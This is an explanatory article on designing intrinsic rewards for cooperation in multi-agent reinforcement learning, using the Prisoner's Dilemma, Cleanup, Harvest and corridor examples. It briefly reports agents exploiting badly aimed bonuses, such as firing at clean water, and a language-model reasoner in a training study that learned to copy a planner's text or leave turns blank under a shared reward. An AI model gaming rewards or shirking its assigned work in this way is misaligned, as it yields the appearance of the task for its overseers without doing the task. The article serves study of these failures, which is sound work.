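# Rewarding cooperation that has no fixed action: why bonuses that work for cleaning a river fail for giving way in a corridor

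## Cooperation as an action and cooperation as a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action, and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Learning is harder when several agents learn in the same world, because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are still changing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides research on cooperation into team games, where all agents share one reward, and mixed-motive games, where each agent has its own reward and may gain from actions that harm the others.

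The environment reward is the reward that the task itself gives, say +1 for eating an apple. Agents that learn from this reward alone tend not to cooperate when selfishness earns more of it, so designers add reward terms to steer what the agents learn, which is called reward shaping. An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that the designer builds into the agent and adds to the environment reward. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call reward shaping and intrinsic reward mathematically equivalent in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. The difference is in interpretation, since researchers think of an intrinsic reward as a drive inside the agent, such as a dislike of unequal shares.

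An intrinsic reward for cooperation is easy to write when cooperating means cleaning a shared river, because the designer can reward cleaning. When it means letting another agent through a doorway, it is much less obvious what to reward, since waiting, advancing and backing up can each help or obstruct. A game in which cooperating is very simple helps show where this difficulty comes from.

### Paying for "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma

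Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, they had a couple of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

Two players each choose "cooperate" or "defect" without knowing the other's choice. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. As a result, two players who each look after themselves get 1 apiece when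 they could have had 3.

Suppose the designer now adds an intrinsic reward of size *b* every time a player chooses "cooperate". One player's payoffs become:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + *b* | 0 + *b* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when 3 + *b* > 5, so when *b* is larger than 2, and the better reply to a defector when *b* is larger than 1. Any bonus above 2 therefore makes cooperating the best reply to both moves, which removes the dilemma. With a bonus of 1.5, cooperating beats defecting against a defector (1.5 to 1) but loses against a cooperator (4.5 to 5), so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this structure Chicken.

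*R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, *T* the temptation payoff of a lone defector, and *S* the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. In general, a selfish player cooperates whatever it believes about its partner if *R* exceeds *T* and *S* exceeds *P*. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) designs incentives to meet both conditions.

The calculation is short because the designer needs to know very little. The bonus depends only on which of two buttons a player pressed, not on the partner's move, the history of play or the players' skill.

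One popular type of added reward, potential-based shaping, provably lacks this power. The designer assigns every state of the world a potential Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the agent's reward at each step, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. An agent gains reward when it enters a high-potential state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, except for minus the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that such shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the sets of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. *ARMS* (2026) still relies on the multi-agent version of this result.

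This guarantee is useful to a designer who only wants faster learning. It also means that this kind of shaping cannot remove a dilemma, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium afterwards. Lu and colleagues also prove that an added reward without the potential form may change the equilibria of some games. A cooperation bonus meant to remove a dilemma therefore cannot have the potential form. Such a bonus can turn a bad equilibrium into a good one, but a badly aimed bonus can also create an equilibrium that nobody wanted, such as one in which an agent repeats the rewarded act just to collect the bonus.

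### When no button says "cooperate"

In most situations of interest, no single action counts as cooperating. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave their agents eight actions on a grid: stepping in each of four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam, and standing still. None of the eight is cooperation. They write, "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions."

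Their formal definition carries the Prisoner's Dilemma over to such games. A sequential social dilemma has three components: a game played over many steps, a set of policies that count as cooperative, and a set of policies that count as defecting. No policy may belong to both sets. The four payoffs keep their letters but change their meaning. *R* is now the total discounted reward an agent can expect when both players follow cooperative policies from some starting state, *T* is what an agent with a defecting policy can expect against a cooperative one, and so on for *S* and *P*. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these payoffs satisfy four inequalities:

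- *R* > *P*: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*: there is a motive to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays) or fear (cooperating with a defector costs).

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 satisfy all four conditions, and both greed and fear are present. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same definition but lets payoffs differ between agents.

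All this assumes that the policies are already sorted into two sets. Leibo and colleagues sort them by measuring a behaviour in how each policy plays and comparing the resulting number with two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and those above the upper one count as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither set, because cooperativeness comes in degrees.

In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples worth 1 each. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a while. The shooter earns no reward for this but can collect apples alone in the meantime. Leibo and colleagues measured the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game. Agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and shot less when apples were plentiful. They took cooperative policies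 from the peaceful training conditions and defecting policies from the hostile ones, played them against each other, and averaged the results to get *R*, *S*, *T* and *P*. Most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both get a larger reward if both are near when one of them catches it. Shots would have been useless as a measure here, so cooperation was measured by the number of wolves present at each capture. Two quite different cooperative policies emerged. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey first and then waited for their partner. So waiting can be cooperative in Wolfpack, but only next to the prey and only if a partner is on the way.

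Leibo and colleagues also mention a narrow corridor, in which an agent may cooperate by standing aside for a partner or defect by blocking a rival. Suppose corridor policies were sorted by the share of time an agent stands still. An agent that waits in a niche while its partner passes would get a high score, but so would one that parks in the middle. An agent that barges in would get a low score, as would one that promptly backs out. Both groups would contain helpers and obstructers, so the payoffs computed from them would mean very little. The definition is still sound, but designers have to work out for themselves which behaviour is worth measuring.

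Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack, another difference that the payoff table cannot represent. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn, since defecting in Gathering requires aiming a beam at a moving rival and cooperating in Wolfpack requires hunting as a pair. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* makes the same point for general readers, that cooperating and defecting may both require difficult sequences of actions. A bonus is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the player lacks only a motive, but an agent in a sequential dilemma may have a motive to cooperate without having learned how.

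### Action signatures

A researcher who classifies policies can wait until training is over and average over thousands of steps. But an agent has to receive an intrinsic reward while it is learning, preferably soon after it does something right. Designers therefore look for an action signature, a single recognisable act or event that marks an agent as cooperating wherever it occurs. They can use three tests to check whether a game has one.

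In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer can easily name the cooperative act because it is one of the available actions. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, contrast that game with the river game, where agents have to build a cooperative policy out of movements and other small decisions. Even there, however, the long trip to the river ends in an event that is easy to name, the removal of some pollution. The designer doesn't need to name everything a cooperative policy does, only something it must include.

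The strictest test is whether the act means the same thing in every state, where a state is everything about the world at a given moment, including the other agents' positions. Acts in shared spaces tend to fail this test. Standing still in a corridor is easy to name and easy for a program to detect, but whether it helps depends on the layout and on who is coming the other way. Firing the beam in Gathering is an intermediate case. Shooting is usually aggressive, and the shooting rate over a thousand steps separates peaceful agents from hostile ones reasonably well. But a single shot into an empty corner harms nobody, and a penalty on every shot would punish it as much as a hit.

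In a simulator, the program that gives the reward can usually detect the cooperative act, because the simulator keeps track of every object. An agent that has to work out its own intrinsic reward from what it can see may not be able to. Grid-world agents often see only a few squares around themselves, and a warehouse robot has no simulator to track objects for it.

Hughes and colleagues write that designers of simulators attach rewards to physical events, not to joint strategies. This is normally an advantage, since a designer can reward agents for apples without foreseeing every strategy that will result. But giving way is a joint strategy, or at least part of one, which explains much of the difficulty in rewarding it. One agent's step backwards becomes a concession only if another agent uses the space.

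### What an intrinsic reward depends on

If a game has an action signature, the designer can write an act-based reward, which is given when the named act occurs. The reputation reward in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) is slightly more elaborate because it compares the amount of pollution an agent has cleaned with the group's average, but it is still based on a count of one act.

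If no signature is available, the designer can leave the act unnamed and pay according to how well other agents are doing. This is an outcome-based reward. Its best-known form takes over from social psychology the notion of social value orientation, which describes how much a person cares about another's gain relative to their own. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), most versions in the literature amount to a weighted sum of one's own reward and other people's. Madhushani and colleagues set both weights with a single angle θ:

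$$\hat{r} = r\cos\theta + \bar{r}\sin\theta$$

where $r$ is the agent's own environment reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of all the other agents, and $\hat{r}$ is what the agent actually learns from. At 0° the agent is purely selfish. At 45° it weighs the others' average as heavily as its own reward, and at 90° it ignores itself. Below 0° it gains from others' losses. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the same formula to a car and a pedestrian.

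In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula can have the same effect as a bonus for cooperating. Against a cooperator, an agent with angle θ gets 3cosθ + 3sinθ for cooperating and 5cosθ for defecting, so cooperating is better once tanθ exceeds 2/3, at about 34°. Against a defector, it gets 5sinθ for cooperating and cosθ + sinθ for defecting, so cooperating is better above about 14°. Any angle from 34° to 90° therefore makes cooperating the best reply to either move. The designer never has to say which move is cooperative, which makes outcome-based rewards very attractive for problems like the corridor.

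The exact formula matters more than the shared name suggests. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) also uses the term social value orientation, but there the agent has a target angle and pays a penalty for missing it. Demir and colleagues write the penalised reward as

$$r - w\,|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{observed}}|$$

where the observed angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. (They smooth the rewards over time before comparing them, which a single round can leave out.) With a target of 45° the agent wants equal rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a heavy enough penalty stops it from exploiting a cooperator, because 5 against 0 is very unequal. But two defectors with 1 each are perfectly equal and pay no penalty, while a lone cooperator is even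 worse off than before. Defecting remains the best reply to a defector however large *w* is. The penalty removes the greed and leaves the fear, so two agents that start out defecting have no reason to stop.

Outcome-based rewards also need information that agents may not have. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) explicitly assumes perfect knowledge of the other agents' rewards. Demir and colleagues criticise that assumption, and also object that comparing outcomes can mislead when agents are in unequal positions. In their example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three, so judging by outcomes alone would make the victim seem selfish. Something similar could easily happen in shared space, where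 an agent with a long route may do badly however considerate its neighbours are.

A third option is to reward an agent for its effect on what others do, or on what they are still able to do. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that rewarding actions with a relatively large effect on another agent's behaviour may increase cooperation. This kind of reward doesn't require specifying a cooperative action or knowing any agent's score. But a large effect isn't necessarily a good one, since an agent that parks in a corridor also changes other agents' behaviour a great deal. Rewards based on others' options are meant to distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones by rewarding an agent for what it makes possible for others.

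According to the same survey, the balance between intrinsic and environment reward is very hard to tune, and whether cooperation follows may depend on the task. This applies to every kind of intrinsic reward. The designer can read the required bonus off the payoff table in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but for a game of a thousand steps, somebody has to train the agents before there is such a table.

### Credit assignment and the lazy agent

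A designer who rewards outcomes no longer has to identify the helpful act, but the agent still has to work out which earlier action caused the reward. This problem is called credit assignment. Lu and colleagues illustrate it with a soccer player who receives no reward until somebody scores, and must then learn from that one signal which of many earlier moves were good. An act-based reward largely avoids the problem because it arrives with the act.

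A second difficulty with several agents is that another agent may have caused the outcome. The simplest outcome-based reward is one common score for the whole team. Du and colleagues point out that when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same score, and neither can tell from it whose action produced it. An agent may then learn to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when a teammate it could not see scored. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call such signals spurious rewards.

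They also named the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and another learns to do next to nothing. In their example, again from soccer, two players share a reward for goals, and one becomes the better shot. When the weaker player shoots, the result is on average much worse, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that would have made it better. The laziness comes from the learning process rather than from free-riding in the usual sense, since both players want the same goals. When Sunehag and colleagues trained two agents as if they were one large agent, one did the work and the other stayed idle.

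Language models have since shown similar behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined a system in which one model plans, another carries out the reasoning, and both learn from a single reward for the final answer. During training, the reasoning model increasingly copied or summarised the planner's text, or left its turn blank. The pair's score on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it, which is too small a drop to prove much. Their measurement of influence is better evidence. They hid one agent's message and recorded how far the next message changed, and found that the reasoning model's influence shrank markedly during training. The training rule also contributed to the problem by favouring conversations with fewer turns, and correcting the rule reduced the laziness but did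 not eliminate it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, treats credit assignment as the field's central bottleneck, which gets worse as tasks stretch to a hundred turns or more.

One known remedy is to give each agent a difference reward, which measures the impact of its own action on the team's score, but computing it takes knowledge of the whole system that designers often lack. Sunehag and colleagues instead train a network to split the team's expected reward into a sum of parts, one for each agent, with each part depending only on what that agent has observed. Another remedy is to share rewards less. Radke and colleagues gave agents a mixture of their own reward, their team's average and the whole population's average, and found that agents with some partly selfish mixtures earned over 30 percent more than agents that shared fully.

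A lazy agent poses a special problem in a corridor because its effect depends on where it stops. When a soccer player stops shooting, the team loses some shots. An agent that has learned to stand still blocks a one-lane passage if it stops inside, but leaves the passage open if it stops one square to the side.

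## Cleaning a river: paying for the act itself

The shared river is in Cleanup, a grid-world game that also has an orchard. The game is popular with researchers who study cooperation, and Hughes and colleagues cite twelve earlier papers that use it.

### How the game works

The usual version has five agents. The one in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, has seven. The river is on one side of the map and the orchard on the other. An episode typically lasts 1,000 steps, and the same things happen on each:

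1. With probability 0.5, a new unit of waste appears in the river.
2. Apples grow on bare spots in the orchard, more slowly the dirtier the river is.
3. Each agent moves, turns, stands still or fires one of two beams. The cleaning beam removes waste a short distance ahead. The fining beam takes 50 points from an agent it hits and costs the shooter 1.
4. An agent that steps onto an apple eats it and gets a reward of 1. Cleaning earns nothing.

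McKee, Hughes and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, give the exact growth rule. If *F* is the fraction of the river that is polluted, an apple grows on a given spot with probability

$$0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F}{0.32}$$

per step. That is 3 percent when the river is clean and 1.5 percent when 16 percent of it is polluted. At 32 percent no apples grow, and no more waste appears either. Each training episode starts in this saturated state, with a bare orchard.

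The cleaning beam has a short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to use it. But any agent can eat the apples, including agents that have never been near the river.

### Why selfish agents leave the river dirty

When each agent learns independently, from its own apples alone, it gets no reward for using the cleaning beam. If apples grow later, they grow on the other side of the map, where agents that stayed behind can reach them first. The cleaner faces a hard credit assignment problem and gets only a small share of the benefit. One agent cleaning alone may also achieve nothing. In the seven-agent version in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine social dilemma games, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. Selfish learners in that version cleaned about 9 river tiles and ended up with a return of zero. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential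 Social Dilemmas* (2019) explains that free-riding works only while somebody else cleans, because if everyone free-rides there is nothing to eat.

People face much the same incentives. McKee and colleagues had groups of five play Cleanup and counted a player as a cooperator in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps. The average number of apples eaten was:

| | The other four clean | The other four do not |
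|---|---|---|
| Player cleans | 372 | 150 |
| Player does not clean | 466 | 110 |

A player who stayed in the orchard while the others cleaned ate 93 more apples than one who joined in. But when nobody else cleaned, a player gained 40 apples by cleaning. For people, then, the game resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players gain by not cleaning when others clean (greed) but not when nobody else does (fear).

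Language model agents also learn to harvest while others clean. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), GPT-6 agents played a game with a river and an orchard and wrote down lessons after each trial. One agent noted that it had eaten 44 apples by harvesting while others cleaned, up from 12 in the previous trial. In another group, of five copies of the same model, one copy ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells in the same trial and ate nothing. These agents understood what cleaning was for but lacked a motive to do it.

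### Paying for each unit of waste

None of the eight actions in Gathering was cooperation. Cleanup adds a ninth action, cleaning, as *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* describes. This is about as close as a grid world gets to having a dedicated action for cooperation. The designer can add a bonus to the agent's reward whenever the cleaning beam removes waste, which takes roughly one line of code.

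Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Should I tear down this wall?*, rewarded agents directly for cleaning a river. They needed competent players to test a method for predicting the effects of changing a map, and standard learning algorithms did not produce any. So they trained one policy with a bonus of 1 per unit of waste removed and another with a penalty of 1 per unit. Each group of five contained between one and four agents of each type. After training, the groups collected close to the optimal number of apples. This shows that a bonus for cleaning can get the river cleaned, but the penalty also guaranteed that some agents would stay in the orchard, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens when every agent gets the same bonus.

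Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gave every agent the same bonus of 0.01 for cleaning, compared with 1 for an apple. Grupen added the bonus because agents took far longer to learn to clean without it, and the aim was to study their social behaviour once it had emerged. This implies that selfish agents may eventually learn to clean without a bonus, whereas those of Guo and colleagues were still at zero after 300 million training steps. The set-ups differ in too many ways to tell which result is more typical.

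Potential-based shaping could not replace either bonus. If the designer used the river's cleanliness as the potential, every agent would gain reward whenever anyone cleaned and lose reward whenever waste came back, whereas the cleaning bonus goes only to the agent that cleaned.

### How large the bonus must be

An agent at the river is not eating apples. Let *h* be the number of apples it could eat per step in the orchard, and *u* the number of units of waste it removes per step at the river, including the time it spends walking there. Each unit then costs it

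$$k = h/u$$

apples, and a bonus of *b* per unit makes cleaning pay better than harvesting when *b* is larger than *k*.

For example, suppose a harvester eats one apple every four steps, which is not far from the average in Kramár and colleagues' groups. Waste appears at a rate of one unit every two steps, and suppose a single skilled cleaner can keep up with it. Then *h* is 0.25, *u* is 0.5, and *k* is half an apple. Several cleaners have to share the same waste, so each removes less and *k* rises. With five agents, this gives:

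| Bonus per unit | Reward per step for one cleaner | For two | For five | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Nobody cleans |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | About two clean and three harvest |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 | All five clean and nobody harvests |

A harvester always gets 0.25 per step. At a bonus of 0.3, even a lone cleaner gets less than that, so the bonus has no effect. At 3, all five agents get more by cleaning than by harvesting, so they stay at the river while the orchard fills with apples. Between 0.5 and 2.5, cleaning becomes less rewarding as more agents do it, and the group divides the work without anyone assigning roles. The upper limit of this range is five times the lower limit because five agents share the waste.

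The bonus must be larger if the act of cleaning carries a penalty. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which firing the cleaning beam carries a penalty of 1. If each shot removes one unit, the bonus must exceed *k* + 1, which is 1.5 in this example.

The example treats *h* as fixed, but in a real game it changes all the time. When the orchard is bare, *h* is zero, and so is *k*. Any bonus then makes cleaning better than wandering among the empty trees. This probably explains how Grupen's 0.01 could help. It is far too small to draw an agent away from a full orchard, but free-riders soon empty the orchard, and then even a very small bonus steers them towards cleaning. Once they have tried it, apples appear, and the environment reward can help reinforce cleaning.

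The calculation also leaves out the extra apples that the cleaner eats later. McKee and colleagues' data on people suggest how much these matter. A player who cleaned for one step more than the group average ate 0.97 fewer apples than the average, but when the group's average rose by one cleaning step, each member ate 3.69 more. If one player in a group of five cleans for one extra step, the group average rises by 0.2 steps, which adds 0.74 apples for everybody. The player also moves 0.8 steps further above the average, which takes away 0.78, so the net loss is about 0.04 apples. This figure is rough, because the data are correlations and groups that clean a lot may simply be better at the game. It is also an average over very different situations. As the table of human results shows, a player who cleans makes up the lost apples when nobody else cleans, but loses many when everybody does.

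So there is no single correct bonus, but a crude one can work. This is partly because cleaning has its own beam, so the program that removes the waste can count the cleaning in the same step. Removing waste also nearly always helps, whatever the other agents are doing and wherever they are. There are exceptions. In the version that people played, apples grow at full speed as long as less than 30 percent of the river is polluted, so cleaning beyond that point only delays the slowdown in growth. A fifth cleaner also adds little where two can keep up. In these cases, the extra cleaning wastes effort but doesn't obstruct anyone.

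Agents also cannot easily exploit the bonus, because they cannot make waste. About 500 new units appear in an episode, and when the river is clean there is nothing left to collect. The designer does have to reward waste removed rather than shots fired, since otherwise an agent could earn the bonus by repeatedly firing at clean water.

### A reward for keeping up with the group

A flat bonus does not settle who should do the cleaning. Nor does a shared reward. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents learned Cleanup from one collective reward, and one of them ended up mostly cleaning while another monopolised the apples. The reputation reward of McKee and colleagues instead compares each agent's cleaning with the group's:

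$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is a running count of the agent's own recent cleaning, and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. The count shrinks by 3 percent on every step and goes up by 1 whenever the agent cleans, so each act of cleaning counts for half as much after about 23 steps. The weight α, drawn at random for each agent, lies between 2.4 and 3.0, and β lies between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent therefore loses about fifteen times as much for falling behind the average as for getting ahead of it by the same amount. If the group's average is 5, an agent with a count of 2 loses about 8 points per step, and an agent with a count of 8 loses about half a point. McKee and colleagues interpret the first term as a concern for reputation and the second as a dislike of being exploited.

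This reward is never positive, so an agent can score only by eating apples, whereas an oversized bonus would let it score by cleaning alone. The reward pushes agents to clean as much as one another but does not specify how much, so if nobody cleans, nobody is below average and the penalty is zero for everyone. The groups still learned to clean. By the end of training the intrinsic reward is small compared with the reward from apples, so Hughes and colleagues see it as a nudge that helps the population discover cleaning. This probably happens because agents fire the cleaning beam at random early on, which raises the average and penalizes those that did not fire it.

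McKee and colleagues then compared the model with people. They recruited 120 participants, put them in groups of five, and had every group play seven episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a unique colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and players saw only their own bar. The artificial agents, 120 for each condition, either received everyone's cleaning record or only that of agents nearby. Group totals per episode were:

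| | Cleaning steps, identifiable | Cleaning steps, anonymous | Points, identifiable | Points, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 422 | 299 | 604 | 339 |
| People | 396 | 337 | 1,227 | 982 |

The rows are not comparable with each other, because people played longer episodes in which apples grew faster. Within each row, anonymity reduced points, but the effect was much weaker in people (20 percent) than in agents (44 percent). Hughes and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that "anonymity destroys human cooperation" in this setting.

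The model also predicted a pattern that is not written into its reward. Identifiable groups took turns at the river more than anonymous ones did, and they were less inclined to divide it into territories. On a scale where 0 means that one member does all the cleaning and 1 means perfect rotation, agents scored 0.56 when anonymous and 0.75 when identifiable, while people scored 0.58 and 0.62. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn. An agent that sees a cleaner come back to the orchard can learn that apples will soon run short unless another agent goes to clean. Dividing up the river would require several agents to stay in separate patches by chance before any of them could learn that it works.

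Reputation is a less certain explanation for the human results. Participants said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 against 1.8 on a seven-point scale). But players who can tell each other apart can also aim their fines at free-riders, and bars that show who has cleaned make it easier to coordinate. Hughes and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may be involved. They analyse the same 120 participants, so their paper does not replicate the finding. They mainly add the argument that models based on other intrinsic rewards, such as those for equal scores, reciprocity or influence, would not predict any effect of anonymity, because those rewards don't depend on who did what.

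They also point out a limitation that matters for other games. Each agent's input includes a measurement of its own and other agents' cleaning, so the designer has already decided that cleaning is the behavior that matters.

### Every game needs its own count

Cleaning is an obvious thing to count in Cleanup, and it means nothing anywhere else. Demir and colleagues note that researchers have to assign the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to behaviours in each game separately. Guo and colleagues ran into this when they wanted to measure cooperation across their suite. An agent's return does not fully describe its behaviour, so they wrote a separate metric for each game, with three layouts of one game sharing a metric:

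| Game | What Guo and colleagues count as cooperation |
|---|---|
| Cleanup | River tiles cleaned |
| Commons Harvest (three layouts) | Apples left on the map |
| Coins | Coins collected in the agent's own colour |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined, which takes two to four agents |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten, which reward everyone except the eater |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received as gifts |
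| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected |

Most of these metrics are counts of an act, and the researchers needed them only to evaluate agents after training. Even so, some of them are misleading. Guo and colleagues give an example from Commons Harvest, where leaving apples on the map allows more to grow. Very altruistic agents may leave so many apples for others that nobody eats any, yet the metric stays high.

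In Coins, when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Selfish agents collected about 101 coins of their own colour, while agents trained with Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition collected 15 and earned more overall. An agent that takes every coin it can will collect many of its own colour, so this count partly measures how active the agent is.

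Even the number of cleaned tiles can fail to distinguish a good group from a mediocre one. Guo and colleagues trained some groups on a fully shared reward and others on a reward in which another agent's apple counted half as much as one's own. Both cleaned about the same number of tiles, roughly 110 and 107, but the fully shared groups earned a reward of 970 and the others 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward made it easier for agents to learn which of their actions had led to reward. The tile count doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only cleaning, while the reward comes from eating apples.

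## Leaving apples uneaten: abstention and rewards built on others' outcomes

Agents in Commons Harvest, often shortened to Harvest, cooperate by leaving apples uneaten, whereas agents in Cleanup cooperate by doing extra work. The Harvest map has patches of apples but no river, and an agent gets an environment reward of 1 for each apple it eats. As in Cleanup, an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, and most versions include the 50-point fining beam.

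### How apples grow back

An eaten apple may grow back, with a probability that depends on how many other apples are within two squares, counting only horizontal and vertical steps. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use faster regrowth than Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) do in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The chance per step is:

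| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Consider a patch of five spots in the shape of a plus sign, far from any other apples. Each spot is within two squares of the other four, so every bare spot has as many apples nearby as the patch has left. Multiplying the number of bare spots by the chance for each gives the expected number of new apples per step:

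| Apples left | Bare spots | New apples per step (Dong) | New apples per step (Hughes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Eating one apple from the full patch is harmless, because a full patch has no room to grow and, under the faster rule, the bare spot refills after ten steps on average. But eating the last apple destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. If the agents always left one apple and ate the others as they grew, the patch would yield about 100 apples over the next 500 steps, so whoever eats the last one gains one apple and deprives the group of about 100.

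The cases in between depend on the version. Going from three apples to two speeds up growth under the faster rule and slows it by 40 percent under the other. On a real map, some apples also matter because they link two patches. Removing one may leave both patches with too few apples to recover.

If five agents share the patch, each one's share of those 100 apples is 20, still far more than 1. A patient agent would leave the last apple if it could count on the others to do the same. But if a neighbour eats it on the next step, the agent that held back gets neither the apple nor the regrowth. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, saw this happen when they trained selfish learners on one map and added players one at a time. With two to four players, all five of their training runs kept the patches alive. With five to seven, the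 agents quickly ate everything and nothing grew back.

### Penalising the right apple

A flat penalty on eating would not teach restraint. With a penalty of 0.4 per apple, each apple would be worth 0.6 instead of 1, and a selfish agent would still eat every apple it could. With a penalty above 1, no agent would eat any. A bonus for leaving apples alone would not teach restraint either, because an agent in a corner with no apples would earn it on every step.

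The penalty has to depend on how many apples are nearby when the agent eats. Demir and colleagues define cooperation in Harvest as not collecting apples in low-density areas. Hughes and colleagues used the same idea to check that the game is a dilemma. They made some agents unable to pick up apples in low-density areas and compared their rewards with those of unrestricted agents.

So Harvest has a weaker action signature than Cleanup. Removing waste nearly always helps, but eating is harmful only in certain states, and the designer has to know the regrowth rule to identify them. With the plus-shaped patch, a penalty for leaving fewer than three apples would be right for the slower rule and slightly wasteful for the faster one. Still, the program can count the nearby apples from the map in the same step, without working out where any other agent is going.

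Researchers who don't use the apple count need a cruder measure. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* describes an experiment that grouped cooperative agents with one another, which required a score for cooperativeness. In Cleanup, the score was the number of steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the group's average. An agent that holds back earns less, but so does one that is bad at finding apples or that others have just fined.

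### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues avoid naming an act at all. They adapt a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. Agent *i* learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

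where $r_i$ is its environment reward on this step and *N* is the number of agents. The weight α applies to being behind and β to being ahead. The reputation reward in Cleanup has the same shape, but it compares how much agents have cleaned, whereas this one compares what they have earned.

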